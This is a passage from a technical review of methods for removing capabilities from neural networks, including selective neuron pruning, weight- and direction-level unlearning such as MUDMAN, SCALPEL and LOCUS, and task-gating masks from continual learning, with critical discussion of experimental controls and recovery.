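In Mistral, setting neurons to zero lowered performance by 12.0 points, while peak ablation, which sets them to their most frequent activation, lowered it by 8.8. At least a quarter of the damage from zeroing therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. The difference in OPT was similar in size but within the variation between runs. In an image model, the three fixed values did about equally well, and in RoBERTa, zeroing did better than peak ablation once 90% of the neurons had been removed.

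Other comparisons disagree on whether zeros or means are the better replacement values. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a stripped-down model needed more of its components to keep working when the rest were replaced with zeros rather than means. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports a preference for zeros because means gave more variable results. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights instead of activations and found that zero and the overall mean had almost the same effect, because the mean weight is close to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to compensate for the mean activation of pruned attention neurons, but early tests went badly, so they kept zero.

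Replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value can disrupt later layers' computation (spoofing). On permitted inputs, this is damage a developer could avoid, which is reason enough to try several replacement values. A researcher also risks misreading the result, because if zeroing a neuron harms a task, the neuron may have been doing nothing for that task except staying at its usual value.

### Deleting target neurons and distractor neurons

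Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, worked with models that already specialise: two versions of Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics and two for programming, each pair with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The target task was the model's speciality. For the mathematics models this meant GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for the programming models it meant HumanEval, where a program counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests. Reading comprehension and everyday conversation served as distractor tasks. Each neuron's score was

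(mean activation on target prompts − mean activation on distractor prompts) / standard deviation over all prompts

so a positive score marks a neuron that is more active on the speciality.

Siam and colleagues, whose main aim was a smaller model, use "selective pruning" to mean deleting the neurons with the lowest scores to protect the target task. Pochinkov and Schoots use the same term for deleting the neurons that matter most to the task they want to remove. In the 2026 study, the counterpart of that procedure is called "reverse pruning". It is clearer to call the first procedure deleting distractor neurons and the second deleting target neurons.

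Deleting target neurons brought the models close to failure on their speciality at about 5% and to collapse near 10%, with incoherent answers and endless repetition. Deleting distractor neurons did much less damage. The 7B mathematics model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.2% when it lost 10% of its neurons and to 57.9% when it lost 35%. The smaller programming model was more sensitive, dropping from 62.8% to 47.6% at the first 5%. Losses generally steepened beyond 15% to 20%, and the models increasingly failed to stop writing. At 30%, almost every answer from the 7B mathematics model ended in a loop, but 68.7% of its answers were still correct because it gave the solution before the loop started.

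Part of this gradual loss comes from the score. It uses the difference between two averages, so a neuron with average activations of 0.5 on the target and 0.8 on the distractors can get the same score as one with averages of 0.1 and 0.4, though the first probably does more for the target. Siam and colleagues acknowledge this. They also recorded activations only while the model read the prompt, but a model does most of its mathematics while writing the answer. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of tokens can matter. In two 1.5B models, scoring attention heads on the final answer instead of the reasoning before it lowered accuracy after pruning by 27.6 and 32.2 points.

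Siam and colleagues then trained the models with distractor neurons removed on about 7,000 examples of the target task, making two passes over the data. They used low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that take little compute to train.

| Model | Original | 20% deleted | After training | 35% deleted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 88.3% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
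| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0% | 68.9% | 74.4% | 22.4% | 51.3% |
| Programming, 7B | 85.4% | 65.9% | 78.1% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| Programming, 1.5B | 62.8% | 32.9% | 44.5% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

At 35%, training restored between 43% and 59% of what each model had lost. These models had kept the neurons most tied to their speciality, so the result does not show whether training can restore a removed capability. Testing that would require training a model after deleting its target neurons, and Siam and colleagues report no such run. Pochinkov and Schoots did not retrain their pruned models either, citing the cost.

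### How much a collapse proves

A model that fails at mathematics after losing its "mathematics neurons" might have failed after losing any neurons, so the experiment needs random pruning as a baseline. Siam and colleagues tested two random selections and found that deleting distractor neurons always preserved performance on the target task better than deleting random ones. This shows that the score helps identify neurons that can be removed with less harm to the target task.

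Random pruning can also look selective, because it harms some abilities more than others. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) pruned the same 1.5B mathematics model at random and tested it on differential equations. Removing 10% of its feed-forward neurons reduced correct solutions from 88% to 22% on second-order equations, but only from 92% to 64% on simpler equations with polynomial right-hand sides. There were only 50 problems of each type, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be noise. *GRASPrune* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama models pruned for compression, where accuracy on GSM8K dropped to almost nothing while scores on two easier question sets declined smoothly.

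A model is therefore likely to fail at mathematics before small talk, whichever neurons a researcher deletes. Siam and colleagues also scored mathematics by whether the answer was right, but scored reading and conversation by how closely the pruned model's replies resembled the original's. Resemblance can stay high even when many more answers are wrong. Koltcov and colleagues found that one standard pruning method lowered the textual overlap between the model's solutions and the reference solutions by only 8%, while the share of correct solutions fell from 88% to 58%.

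Deleting distractor neurons harmed reading and conversation more than deleting target neurons did, but it harmed mathematics and programming less. A general weakening of the model would not produce this reversal, so difficulty can't explain the whole result. The reversal is better evidence of specialised neurons than the collapse at 10% is.

The collapse alone is weak evidence because some neurons are vital to everything the model does. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) masked units one at a time in a 70B model and asked it each time for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. Their search found the same few units whatever text they used, provided it had more than ten tokens. Most of these units were outputs of the feed-forward layers, not units in the middle of those layers.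 They still show how pruning the top-ranked units could destroy the forbidden task just because one of them was vital, even if none was specific to that task. Something similar may have happened to Llama 2 in the toxicity experiment.

A model's score on the forbidden task doesn't show whether pruning also damaged its other abilities. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports one comparison in which GPT-2 XL could still recite 473 memorised passages after targeted pruning of attention heads, but only 330 after the same number of heads were pruned at random. The random pruning had also severely damaged the model's general language ability.

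A stricter baseline would delete random neurons that resemble the chosen ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this for individual weights. Its control removes 1,000 random weights from the same matrices, and with the same spread of sizes, as the 1,000 targeted weights. This control barely changed general abilities. A version for neurons would match them by layer and typical activation, to test whether the target neurons matter because of their task or just because their activations are large. Neither of the two main studies reports such a control.

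A successful deletion is also ambiguous evidence about a neuron's importance, which depends partly on which other neurons remain. Koltcov and colleagues had an AI agent search for neurons that could be deleted from the mathematics model without its answers drifting from the reference solutions. One run deleted 15% of the feed-forward neurons and another deleted 12.5%. Each set contained more than 30,000 neurons, but the two had only 86 in common. Both pruned models still solved about 85% of the second-order equations, so the model could do without either set while the other remained.

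If a model fails a test after certain neurons are pruned, the rest of the network, as currently trained, can't pass that test without them. This doesn't establish that those neurons stored the relevant knowledge. They might have carried a signal that later layers needed in order to use knowledge stored elsewhere, in which case further training might only have to build a new route to it.

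## Whether a capability sits in neurons of its own

Selective pruning can remove a forbidden task without harming others only if it depends on neurons that the permitted tasks don't need. Pochinkov and Schoots found neurons that matter much more to code than to prose, but deleting them still lowered accuracy on general text. One explanation is that the capabilities are separate, but each is a pattern across many neurons, which makes the neuron the wrong unit to remove. Another is that the capabilities share some of the same computation. A more precise tool would reduce the damage in the first case, but no tool can fully separate capabilities that share computation.

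### Neurons with several functions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on unrelated kinds of input. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, discuss several explanations. The simplest is that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for giving each function its own neuron. Suppose a network has to carry two quantities, a and b, on two neurons. It could put a on one and b on the other. It could also put a + b on one and a − b on the other, since later layers can recover both quantities by adding and subtracting. Deleting either neuron then damages both quantities. The pair of activations is

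(a + b, a − b) = a(1, 1) + b(1, −1)

so a developer who removes everything along the direction (1, 1) deletes a and leaves b untouched. The two quantities were separate all along, but not neuron by neuron.

Another explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features of their input than they have neurons. For example, two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Later layers measure how far the activations point in each direction and ignore negative readings. If one feature is present at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so the network makes no error. If two are present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Sharing neurons therefore causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together, which is true of most topics in a large body of text.

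Crowding also limits more precise methods of removal. Removing one of the three directions deletes its quantity completely, but it also reduces the other two to three-quarters of their strength, because the directions aren't at right angles. The damage is worse when two tasks need the same quantity. A model that writes programs from English instructions has to understand English, and a developer can't delete that understanding for programming alone, whichever direction they remove.

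### Clusters in networks trained on many tasks

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) return to an experiment published in 2019 by the neuroscientist Guangyu Robert Yang and co-authors. Yang's group trained recurrent networks, which process input over time and feed their own activations back in at each step. Each network had 256 neurons and learned 20 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give monkeys, such as reporting the stronger of two stimuli. For every neuron and task, the group measured how much the neuron's activation varied with the stimulus. The neurons fell into about a dozen clusters, each responding mainly in some of the tasks.

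The group then lesioned the clusters, switching off all the neurons in a cluster at once. In two of the tasks, the network received two kinds of stimulus and had to judge only one. Switching off the neurons that responded mainly in one of these tasks made the network fail that task but left its performance on the others intact. Switching off the neurons that responded in both tasks impaired performance on every decision task. The clusters matched processes, such as selecting a stimulus or making a decision, better than they matched whole tasks. A task can therefore be pruned from such a network without harming other tasks only if it has a process that they don't use. The simple comparison task had no such process, because every neuron that served it also served a version with a delay between the stimuli.

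Whether clusters formed depended mostly on the activation function, and the group did not know why. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had over five clusters. Tanh squeezes every activation into the range from −1 to 1, and about 80% of the networks with tanh or a variant of it had only two clusters, the minimum the clustering method allowed.

Saha and colleagues trained new networks on 11 of these tasks and compared two that share no computation: picking the stronger stimulus, and responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus. Their measure of specialisation, which comes from the 2019 work, is the fractional task variance

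(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

where V_A is the variance of a neuron's response across the conditions of task A. It is 1 for a neuron that responds only in task A, −1 for one that responds only in task B, and 0 for one that responds equally in both. Ignoring the sign, it was 0.74 in the softplus network, where 74% of neurons counted as specialised. In the tanh network it was 0.39, and 30% were specialised.

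A neuron can respond during a task without being needed for it, so Saha and colleagues also deleted parts of each network. They looked for a double dissociation, in which one deletion harms only task A and another harms only task B. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. If the deletions lower accuracy on their intended tasks by 60 and 50 percentage points, and on the other task by 10 and 20, the index is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

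They ran this test on groups of neurons, on directions found by rotating activation space, and on directions, not necessarily at right angles, found by a more flexible linear transformation. They trained each transformation so that one block of the new coordinates was enough for task A and another for task B. Then they set one block to zero at every time step and converted the result back into ordinary activations.

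| What the deletion removes | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a flexible linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, deleting neurons damaged other tasks too much to produce any dissociation, but deleting directions separated the tasks fairly well. Because the directions had the advantage of being trained, Saha and colleagues also trained a search for the best assignment of whole neurons, but it reached only 0.08.

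They also extended the analysis to pretrained models, where the evidence is weaker. In a Swin image model, they looked for separate directions for an image's content and its artistic style, then tested whether an image's nearest neighbours along the style directions shared its style. Style matches were 16.1 times as common there as along the content directions, but only 1.1 times as common when they sorted the existing coordinates into two groups. Syntax and meaning separated in a similar way in language models. These tests measure where information is, but they didn't delete anything to see which abilities survived. They also used the output of a late layer instead of the neurons inside feed-forward layers. The coordinates of that output have no activation function to give them separate roles, so mixing there is weak evidence about the neurons that selective pruning deletes.

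### Subtasks that share nothing and still tangle

Michaud and colleagues wanted to make narrow models, which keep one skill and lose the rest. They built an artificial problem in which they knew exactly how the skills were related. The input is a string of ones and zeros. Control bits at the start indicate which groups of the remaining bits matter, and the network has to answer whether those groups together contain an odd number of ones. A network that has learned the simple tasks, in which only one control bit is on, can combine their answers to solve tasks with several on.

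This hierarchy strongly affected learning. Of 40 networks trained on four simple tasks and their 16-bit combination, 27 learned the combination. None of the 40 networks trained on the combination alone learned it, even after two billion examples. A network that builds a complex skill from simpler ones may also reuse the simpler ones elsewhere, so its skills would share neurons. Michaud and colleagues call the problem contrived and point out that developers train many useful narrow models on narrow data.

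The pruning experiment used networks trained on two families of subtasks with separate input bits. The aim was to keep one family's combined task and remove the other's. Each neuron was scored by how much the loss on the wanted task changed when that neuron was deleted, and the lowest-scoring neurons were pruned first. Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly, but training on that task for 1,000 more steps could often restore it. That was too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so recovery meant that part of the mechanism had survived.

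When Michaud and colleagues pruned networks as far as they could without losing the wanted task, a little training could often restore some of the unwanted one. How entangled the two tasks were depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning for one removed the other. Since the task families used separate inputs, and some networks kept them apart, the entanglement was largely due to chance in training.

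### Moving a skill into fewer neurons before pruning

Because nothing in ordinary training keeps the skills apart, Michaud and colleagues trained the networks further on the wanted task with an added penalty called group lasso:

R = the sum over all neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

The penalty favours concentrating weights in few neurons. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty, while splitting those weights between two neurons adds 3 + 4 = 7, although the squared weights sum to 25 either way. After 10,000 steps with the penalty, pruning could go further without harming the wanted task, and training could no longer restore the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

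This is a good result for making a narrow model, but it doesn't transfer directly to removing one capability from a general model. The extra training used only the wanted task, so the penalty could erase whatever that task didn't need. A developer who wants to keep everything except virology would have to include all the permitted tasks in the training, and the penalty could then erase much less. Developers can instead separate capabilities from the start of training.

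On more natural data, Michaud and colleagues mainly compared ways of making small models. They started with an image classifier that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and tried to get a smaller network that scored 97% on even digits. For a given network size, pruning needed fewer training examples than training from scratch or distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Only pruning consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

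They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B to keep its ability to predict Python code. The loss on Python rose quickly as they deleted neurons, but a little further training on Python restored the model's performance. Training with group lasso first made the model easier to prune but slightly reduced its performance. Pruning without group lasso and then retraining seemed more efficient overall, and it needed less data than distillation or training from scratch.

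As a control, Michaud and colleagues pruned random components from some models. After a moderate amount of recovery training, these models did as well on Python as models that had lost the components with the least estimated effect on it. They infer that the model has no clear division into "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their scores can detect.

In Pochinkov and Schoots's experiments, by contrast, pruning harmed performance on code much more than on general text. The two results are compatible, because some neurons can matter much more to code than to prose even if most of the neurons that code needs also serve other text. Recovery training can also hide a difference, because it repairs the damage from a badly chosen deletion as well as from a well-chosen one. Michaud and colleagues tested the digit classifiers and language models only on the task they wanted to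 keep, so their experiments don't show what else the pruned models had lost.

### Cutting single weights

Deleting a feed-forward neuron from a large model deletes all of its thousands of incoming and outgoing weights. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried deleting individual weights instead, scoring each weight by multiplying the activations on its two sides. This worked "dramatically better" than deleting the neurons that were most active on the forget set and least active on the retain set. They conclude that neurons are too coarse a unit.

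They give no figures for the comparison, however, and ran it on a model with only 14 million parameters, using Python as the forbidden task. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the same project, lists both kinds of deletion among the failed methods. Ordinary gradients, which measure how the loss changes as each weight changes, worked better for finding what to edit.

Gradients don't guarantee selectivity either. When the researchers trained a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it also forgot that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The effect barely reached languages with other alphabets, and the researchers suspect that the model mostly unlearned the English word "capital" in that context. The two facts share part of the route by which the model reads the question, but the answers may still be stored separately. An edit could in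 principle remove one answer without changing that route.

Their remedy, Disruption Masking, compares two gradients for each weight, g_u for forgetting and g_r for the retain set:

update with g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign; otherwise leave the weight alone

A weight therefore changes only in a direction that should also help the retain set, and about half the weights qualify at any time. Sondej and colleagues limited collateral damage by rejecting any run that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05 or, in the biology tests, lowered MMLU by more than one point. They measured removal after a fixed amount of retraining on the forget set, and their full method beat TAR, the previous best, by 40%. Masking accounted for most of the improvement. Editing the weights leading into the feed-forward neurons worked best, probably because only these weights can switch a neuron off. The edit may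 thus work partly by silencing neurons, even though the method selects weights individually.

### Low-rank edits

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, describe a capability as a small set of directions spread over the whole model. They add a correction to each weight matrix W in the attention and feed-forward layers:

W + (α/r) · B · A

The matrix A measures the layer's input along r directions, B uses the result to produce an output along r directions, and α sets the scale. With r = 2, the correction responds to only two patterns in an input that may have thousands of dimensions. Training adjusts A and B until the model gives the right and wrong answers to the forbidden task about the same probability. A second objective keeps the correction's output near zero on general text, and two penalties keep its weights small and sparse.

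Fu and colleagues compared this with eight methods that locate important components, adding noise to the components each method located. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B on translation and on identifying which of two people a sentence refers to. General ability is the average accuracy on 24 kinds of task.

| Method | Accuracy lost, translation | Accuracy lost, names | Perplexity after removal, names | General ability after removal, names |
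|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 11.1 | 50% |
| Low-rank edit | 20 points | 43 points | 11.2 | 49% |
| Noise, by causal tracing | 10 points | 38 points | 104 | 4% |
| Noise, by attribution patching | 10 points | 30 points | 19.7 | 25% |

The low-rank edit did very little damage to other abilities, but the comparison doesn't establish that directions are better than neurons. Fu and colleagues trained their edit to protect general text, while the noise had no such protection, and they didn't compare the edit with selective pruning of neurons. Each task also had only 20 to 40 test examples, so one answer could shift the result by 2.5 to 5 points. In another comparison, the loss of common-sense accuracy ranged from 10 points in Qwen3 to 38 in Ministral.

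An edit of rank 8 worked no better than one of rank 2 on any of the five tasks. A rank of 1 was enough to lower accuracy by 44 points on moral reasoning, but by only 3 on common sense. Fu and colleagues take these results as a sign that capabilities occupy few dimensions, but the results may only show that editing a few dimensions is enough to spoil the final choice between two answers. Fu and colleagues also caution that the two directions need not be the only or smallest basis of the capability. *SCALPEL* reports no recovery test that could distinguish spoiling that choice from removing the capability.

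### Locating a capability and projecting it out

Das and Roy (2026) introduce LOCUS in *Where, What, and How to Forget*. LOCUS combines a search for the right place with a search for the right directions, starting from pairs of questions on the same topic, one hazardous and one benign.

1. Das and Roy swap activations between the paired questions, one module at a time. If putting the benign activation into the hazardous run lowers the model's preference for the correct answer, the module is necessary to the capability. The reverse swap tests whether the module is sufficient.
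2. Within the modules that matter most, they mark a small share of weights as editable.
3. They take the differences between the paired activations and find the few directions that account for most of the variation. These form the capability subspace. Data for the permitted tasks give a utility subspace in the same way.
4. They remove from the capability subspace whatever lies in the utility subspace, and then weaken the layer's response to the directions that remain.
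5. They train the editable weights to forget, after deleting the part of each update that would affect the permitted tasks.

On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on WMDP fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, a loss of about 63% of the model's margin over guessing. The model kept 95.8% of its score on general benchmarks. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered WMDP accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of the general score. Results for two smaller models were similar. The loss in ordinary biology or computer security could be larger than the drop in the general score.

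The capability was concentrated in some modules but not confined to them. The top fifth of modules accounted for 47% to 58% of the total causal effect in the three models, compared with 20% if the effect were spread evenly, and the rest was spread over a long tail of modules. Letting 1% of the weights change lowered WMDP accuracy to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of general performance. Raising the share to 5% lowered WMDP accuracy by another 2.4 points but also reduced general performance by 4.3 points.

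Das and Roy also measured the overlap between the capability and utility subspaces, on a scale from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 when one contains the other. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.32. If the utility subspace had 32 dimensions in a space of 4,096, its expected overlap with a random subspace would be 32/4,096, or less than 0.01. Real activations favour some directions, which raises the overlap of any two subjects, but the capability and utility subspaces clearly share something. Avoiding the shared directions helped only a little at a WMDP accuracy of about 43%, raising retained performance from 94.8% to 95.7%, though the benefit grew with stronger removal.

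In the recovery tests, accuracy on WMDP started near 40% for every method. Das and Roy then pushed the model's activations back towards the capability, or briefly retrained the model on the forbidden subject. Accuracy rose in every case, but more slowly after LOCUS. They write that LOCUS delays recovery but does not prevent it.

### The wrong unit or a real overlap

The tanh network is the best evidence that the neuron can be the wrong unit to delete. Saha and colleagues kept the network and tasks the same and changed only what they deleted, and the dissociation index rose from 0.00 to 0.47. The parity networks also support this, because some of them kept the two families of subtasks separate, which they could not have done if the subtasks needed shared machinery.

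In both cases, however, the researchers had chosen tasks with little or nothing in common. Yang's decision tasks did share a process, and deleting the neurons involved in it impaired all of them. Fu and colleagues found that related capabilities needed similar low-rank edits. With LOCUS, general performance fell as removal grew stronger, even though the method avoided the directions that the permitted tasks used most. Both explanations are therefore probably right, for different pairs of tasks. Damage to distant subjects may come largely from cutting whole neurons, while damage to neighbouring ones, such as vaccine research when the target is weapons-related virology, is more likely to come from real overlap between the capabilities.

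To measure how much damage comes from cutting the wrong unit and how much from real overlap, researchers would have to remove one capability from the same language model by neurons, by weights and by directions, until all three versions scored the same on the forbidden task. They would then have to compare the losses in neighbouring subjects. The comparison by Sondej and colleagues comes closest, but without figures it can't settle the question. The answer affects how much a developer gains from a gate, because a better permanent edit can avoid the first kind of damage but not the second.

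## Small networks trained with a task signal

Researchers use gates in continual learning because a network that learns one task and then another usually gets much worse at the first. The weights that mattered for the old task change to suit the new one. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) notes that this doesn't happen when training mixes data from both tasks, but mixing requires keeping the old data. Some researchers instead gave each task its own part of the network.

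A task signal alone isn't enough to stop a network from forgetting an earlier task. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on pictures of a blurred blob. One task depended on the blob's horizontal position and the other on its vertical position, and an extra input indicated the current task. After learning the tasks one after the other, the network applied the second rule to both. It had learned to ignore the task signal because neither task required it when trained alone. The researchers then set the signal's connections by hand so that it pushed each hidden neuron on in one task and off in the other, and the network no longer forgot the first task.

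### The mask equation

The basic form of a task gate is

h' = m(t) ⊙ h

where h is the list of activations in a hidden layer and m(t) is the mask for task t.

The mask also affects learning. No error signal passes through a neuron that is off, so training doesn't change its incoming or outgoing weights. A weight between two gated layers changes only when the neurons at both ends are on, so two tasks with different masks mostly train different weights.

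### Random masks

Masse and colleagues silence a randomly chosen 80% of the hidden neurons for each task, a method they call context-dependent gating. They tested it on 100 tasks, each made by shuffling the pixels of the same handwritten digits in a different way. Their network had two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons. Without protection against forgetting, it could learn any single task to 98.5% accuracy, but its average accuracy was 19.1% after it had trained on all 100.

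Random masks alone raised that average to 61.4%. They didn't do better probably because later tasks changed the weights that earlier tasks relied on. Each task uses 20% of the neurons in each layer, so it uses 4% of the weights between the two layers (0.2 × 0.2). After nine more tasks, about 69% of the first task's weights there are still untouched (0.96 to the ninth power), and measured accuracy after ten tasks was still 97.1%. After 99 more tasks, under 2% of those weights are untouched.

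Masse and colleagues therefore combined the masks with weight stabilisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

c × the sum over all weights of Ω_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i,old is its value before the current task, Ω_i is its estimated importance to earlier tasks, and c sets the strength of the penalty. They also divided ImageNet, a collection of photographs, into 100 tasks of ten classes each.

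| Method | Shuffled digits | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| Random masks | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| Stabilisation | 82.3% | 12.3% |
| Stabilisation, with the task as an extra input | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| Stabilisation and random masks | 95.4% | 50.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison. Both networks received a task signal, so the better result with masks must come from silencing neurons. The ImageNet scores without a task signal are close to the 10% expected from guessing, partly because the same ten outputs stood for different classes in each task. When every class had its own output, stabilisation alone reached 51.1%.

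The masks also helped recurrent networks that learned 20 tasks like those in Yang's lesion experiments. Average accuracy was 98.2% with stabilisation and masks, compared with 80.0% when the networks received the task signal only as an extra input.

### Learned masks

Random masks ignore any similarity between tasks. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, had the network learn its masks along with its weights. Each neuron's mask value for a task is

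a = σ(s × e)

where e is a learned number, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and s controls how sharp the rise is. At the start of each pass through the data, s is close to zero and every neuron is about half on. It then climbs to 400, at which point an e of 0.05 gives a mask value of almost exactly 1 and an e of −0.05 gives almost exactly 0. Gradual sharpening is necessary because a strict on-off switch would give training no slope to follow.

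To protect old tasks, Serrà and colleagues multiply each weight's update by

1 − min(a_i, a_j)

where a_i and a_j are the highest mask values that any earlier task gave to the neurons at the weight's two ends. If an earlier task used both neurons, the weight barely moves. If either neuron is unused, the weight is free to change. A further penalty discourages each task from switching on neurons that no earlier task has used, while reusing old ones costs nothing.

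They tested the method on eight image datasets in ten random orders, and measured forgetting with the ratio

(accuracy − chance level) / (accuracy after joint training − chance level) − 1

which is 0 if the network does as well as one trained on all the tasks together, and −1 if it is guessing. After eight tasks, hard attention averaged −0.06, the best of the other methods −0.11, and ordinary training with no protection −0.66. For a task with a chance level of 10% and a joint-training accuracy of 80%, these ratios correspond to accuracies of about 76%, 72% and 34%.

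Learned masks aren't always better than random ones. Masse and colleagues ran hard attention on their 100 shuffled-digit tasks and got 93.0% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for random masks combined with stabilisation after the same amount of training. However, Serrà and colleagues consider shuffled digits a misleading test, because so many pixels are near zero that the important weights are unusually easy to find and freeze.

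Protecting weights also uses up the network's capacity. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that hard-attention methods degrade drastically once a long series of tasks has exhausted this capacity, and it addresses the problem by allowing small changes to the protected weights.

### Removing a task on request

These methods record which neurons or weights belong to which task, and this record can also guide deletion. *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein, 2025) uses it to meet legal requests to delete personal data. The network learns image tasks one at a time and may have to remove one at any point, when most of the original data are no longer available. The masks apply to individual weights instead of neurons.

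1. For each new task, every weight gets an importance score, and only the highest-scoring share in each layer, such as 10%, takes part. Training adjusts the scores and any weights that no earlier task has claimed. The new task can borrow earlier tasks' weights but can't change them.
2. After training, the researchers store the mask and a few examples, together with the network's outputs on them. They give fresh random values to all weights outside the stored masks, so that these weights hold no trace of the task.
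3. To remove a task, they randomise every weight that its data trained, and delete its mask and examples.
4. If later tasks had borrowed any of those weights, the researchers retrain just the borrowed ones for 50 steps on the later tasks' stored examples.

Suppose task 1 trains weights A, B and C, and task 2 reuses C and trains D and E. Removing task 2 randomises D and E and doesn't affect task 1. Removing task 1 randomises A, B and C, so C must be retrained for task 2. In the experiments, only 1% to 4% of the network's weights needed such retraining.

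Accuracy on a removed task falls to chance. To measure how much accuracy the remaining tasks lose, Özdenizci and colleagues compared the method with using a separate full-sized network for each task, where deleting a network removes its task.

| Dataset | Tasks removed | Accuracy on remaining tasks, shared network | Accuracy on remaining tasks, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 5 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
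| CIFAR-100 | 3 of 10 | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 of 10 | 71.2% | 73.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3 of 20 | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 of 20 | 59.2% | 62.1% |

Removing a task slightly lowers accuracy on the others, and the loss grows with the number of removals. Each of three removals lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 0.4 to 0.6 points on average. Without the retraining, accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-100 tasks would have been 70.2% instead of 72.4%. But the shared network with all ten CIFAR-100 masks takes up only 107 megabytes, compared with 813 for ten separate networks.

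Sharing weights can also improve accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet split into 100 two-class tasks, the shared network reached 86.1%, while a version whose tasks couldn't reuse each other's weights reached 83.8%. That version needs no repairs after a removal, so a developer has to choose between higher accuracy and removal without repairs.

Özdenizci and colleagues call the removal exact, meaning the resulting network has the same probability distribution as one never trained on the task. That claim seems too strong when later tasks reuse weights from earlier ones. In the example, D and E adapted to the old value of C, and step 3 leaves them unchanged when it removes task 1. The stored outputs used to retrain C also came from a network that contained C's old value. Any remaining traces are probably far too faint for the network to perform task 1. That is enough for removing a capability, but a strict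 privacy guarantee would require that no traces remain.

### Deleting only the mask

The original studies tested each task with its own mask because they were measuring how much the network remembered. A developer who wants to restrict a capability needs to know what the network can do with the wrong mask or no mask. With the random masks of Masse and colleagues, another task's mask would leave active only about a fifth of the neurons that the correct mask uses, so accuracy would probably be poor, though this is an untested prediction.

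The closest measurements come from Özdenizci and colleagues, who compared their method with PackNet and WSN, two earlier designs that also store a weight mask for each task. They removed a task from these networks by deleting its mask and leaving the weights unchanged. The table gives accuracy after three removals.

| Dataset | Chance level | PackNet, removed tasks | PackNet, remaining tasks | WSN, removed tasks | WSN, remaining tasks |
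|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 75.8% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 58.2% | 75.0% | 51.5% | 73.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 50.7% | 60.5% | 15.2% | 63.7% |

In five of the six cases, the network kept more than half of its margin over guessing. On CIFAR-100, PackNet's margin on the removed tasks was 74% of its margin on the remaining ones. This may be because later PackNet tasks reuse all the weights of earlier ones, so a removed task's weights are still used under later tasks' masks. WSN's tasks reuse only some earlier weights, which may explain WSN's low score on Tiny ImageNet. Even there, all the trained weights are still in the network, and a different mask might give a higher score.

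### Working out the gate from examples

A lost mask matters less if someone can reconstruct it. Njupoun, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning*, built networks that do this routinely. Each layer contains several weight matrices side by side, and every neuron has an adjustable gain, or multiplier, for each matrix:

h = Γ_1 ⊙ (W_1 · x) + Γ_2 ⊙ (W_2 · x) + …

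where x is the activity from the layer below. All tasks share the matrices W, but each task has its own gains Γ. A gain of 1 leaves a matrix's contribution to the neuron unchanged, 0.4 weakens it and 0 removes it.

The gains come from a small set of labelled examples. Working backwards from the correct answers, the algorithm calculates a target activation for every layer. It then sets each gain by a formula, with no gradual training:

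gain = sign(b) × max(|b| − α, 0) / a

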